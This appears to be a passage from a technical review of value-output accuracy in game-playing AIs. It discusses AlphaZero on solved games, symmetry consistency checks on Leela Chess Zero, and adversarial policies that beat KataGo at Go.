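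Some later researchers still assume the logit link. Barthelemy, in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), calls it a natural assumption and applies it to the gap between the best two moves. That may be adequate for a rough measure of how clear a decision is, but after Regan fitted the best move, his largest errors were on the second-best move.

### AlphaZero in games with known answers

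In chess and Go, nobody can check most value outputs against perfect play. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) therefore trained AlphaZero on three solved games, for which a computer can work out the correct result of a position: tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. Training took 500,000 games for tic-tac-toe, 1.75 million for the 4 × 4 version and 7.5 million for Connect Four. AlphaZero ran 25 simulations per move in both versions of tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four.

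Researchers suspected that the policy and value outputs might disagree, because AlphaZero's training penalises errors in each output separately and never penalises a contradiction between them. A network's policy output can put nearly all its probability on a winning move while its value output predicts a loss.

Ordinary tic-tac-toe has few enough legal positions to check them all. Grupen and colleagues tested each trained program in 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent, with five random seeds. The program soon learned to play optimally. They then compared the value output with the correct value in every legal position. Many outputs were wrong, some by nearly the maximum amount. A squared error above 1 means that the network favoured the wrong side in a position that one player should win. A squared error above 3.5 means that it gave less than −0.87 to a won position, or more than 0.87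 to a lost one.

The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these, the policy output favored the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. That prediction was wrong both under perfect play and as an estimate of the program's own results, since that move wins the game. Grupen and colleagues conclude that the search hides such errors. In a short game, the search can often reach the actual result, so the program may still play well when its first evaluation is badly wrong.

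To measure disagreement, they turned the value outputs after each legal move into a second set of probabilities:

π_v(a|s) = exp(v_a) / Σ_b exp(v_b)

where v_a is the value after move a for the player who made it. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaZero's search policy and π_v.

This is close to the slope test, but with σ fixed at 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. Such a large σ makes π_v very flat. Suppose one of nine legal moves wins, the other eight lose, and the network values all nine correctly. π_v gives the winning move only 48%. A program that always played the winning move would have a divergence of 0.73, although its moves and values were both exactly right. With σ at 0.16, which matches the 0.080 from the three-move example, the divergence would be about 0.00003.

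Some of the reported misalignment may therefore be a difference in scale. One of the paper's comparisons also supports this. Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that its training covered the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, but its misalignment was even higher than the ordinary version's. They take this as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. But a confident policy and accurate values would also produce a high score under their formula. Fitting σ before calculating the divergence would distinguish between the two explanations.

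Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses its training moves from π_v instead of the search policy. It also rotates or reflects each training position, or swaps the players' pieces, and adds the version whose value output differs most from the original's. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS halved the misalignment. The share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell to 0.6%, about a seventh of the original share. The average error in generalising to unfamiliar positions fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

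For the larger games, Grupen and colleagues searched for positions that AlphaZero valued inaccurately. They made it play 100,000 matches against itself, always choosing the move its search rated least likely, which led it into endgames it had seldom seen. They kept the endgame positions where its squared value error exceeded 1, and found 10,241 in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

| Game and measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS | Reduction |
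|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 | 76% |
| Connect Four, squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |
| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 | 56.5% |

These are large improvements, and they did not slow learning. But an average squared error above 1 is still poor, because outputting zero in every position would give an error of at most 1. Grupen and colleagues also chose positions where AlphaZero made mistakes, which favours any other network in the comparison. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since three separately trained copies of AlphaZero made large errors in the 4 × 4 game.

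It is less clear why the remedy works. Since π_v is so flat, choosing moves from it leads the program into more varied positions. The value output may have improved mainly because it was trained on this wider range of positions, as it was when training began from random positions. In his dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), Grupen credits the method with both better exploration and better value estimates, so lower misalignment need not mean that the program now chooses moves by their values.

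### Positions that should have equal values

Solved games are small, but the rules of chess imply that certain positions must have equal values. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used these equalities to test Leela Chess Zero. In positions without pawns or castling, they rotated and reflected the board. In ordinary positions, they exchanged White's and Black's set-ups. They also compared evaluations before and after a forced move, when a player has only one legal option, and before and after the move that Leela recommended. The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1.

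| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%.

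The rates in the first row look high partly because Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference among several versions of each position. They also generated these positions at random, and masters rarely reach similar ones. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. The evaluations in the table come from searches of 400 positions, and those in the comparison with random sampling come from searches of 1,600, so neither set measures the network's raw value output. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

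A value that assumes perfect play stays the same after the best move, but a value averaged over the moves players might choose should rise slightly. In the three-move example, the average rises from 0.129 to 0.20 on this scale, which exceeds the first threshold in the table even though there is no error. A forced move is a cleaner test because the average contains only one move.

Symmetry is also a weaker requirement when the values estimate the results of human games. Rotating the board does not change who wins under perfect play, but people may play worse from an unfamiliar arrangement. A network trained on human games could therefore be accurate even if it gives a position and its rotation different values.

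*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar test for the chess evaluations of language models, using a left–right reflection of the board. The reflection moves the kings from the e-file to the d-file, where the normal rules do not allow castling, so one or both sides lost castling rights in 349 of the 500 pairs of positions. A language model can give the two positions in such a pair different values without being inconsistent, so the remaining 151 pairs are the stricter test.

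### A new opponent

A value output can forecast results accurately and still fail when the opponent changes. As Rawat and Rust point out for chess, the transition probabilities in a model of one player include the opponent's replies. Self-play trains the value output on results that follow from the program's own replies, so a new opponent brings different transition probabilities from those in training.

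In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well in general, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

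Suppose KataGo's value output is 0.9 in some position, which corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, but the adversary wins nearly every game from there. KataGo might still win 95% of games from that position if it also played the other side, because it would never find the adversary's plan. The value output would then be accurate for self-play but not for games against the adversary. Or KataGo might lose often even against itself, in which case the output is wrong for self-play too. Letting KataGo play both sides from the position many times would show which explanation is right.

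The losses show that KataGo's play is not perfect, because a perfect player in a game like Go gets at least the perfect-play result against every opponent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a program's exploitability as its worst-case loss compared with perfect play. An adversary that wins gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might inflict a larger loss, but winning nearly all games against ordinary opponents does not give an upper bound.

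Developers can add the new opponent's games to the training data, but Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also examines replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The resulting program reached a superhuman level, but it trained more slowly and played worse with the same amount of computing.

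Grupen and colleagues suggest that value errors in rarely visited positions may explain why such attacks succeed. This is plausible, because deliberately odd play in their small games led AlphaZero to positions it misjudged. But they did not test the idea on KataGo. A weakness in the policy output could also contribute by keeping the search from exploring the refutation.

An economist with a model of a player's payoffs and beliefs would predict results against a new opponent by replacing the transition probabilities and solving the model again. An analyst can't do this with a value output, because its weights combine the rules, the program's own play and the old opponent's replies. The analyst has to simulate new games, using the policy output for one side and the new opponent's move probabilities for the other. The forecast's accuracy still depends on how accurate the policy output is in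 the positions that the new opponent chooses to reach.
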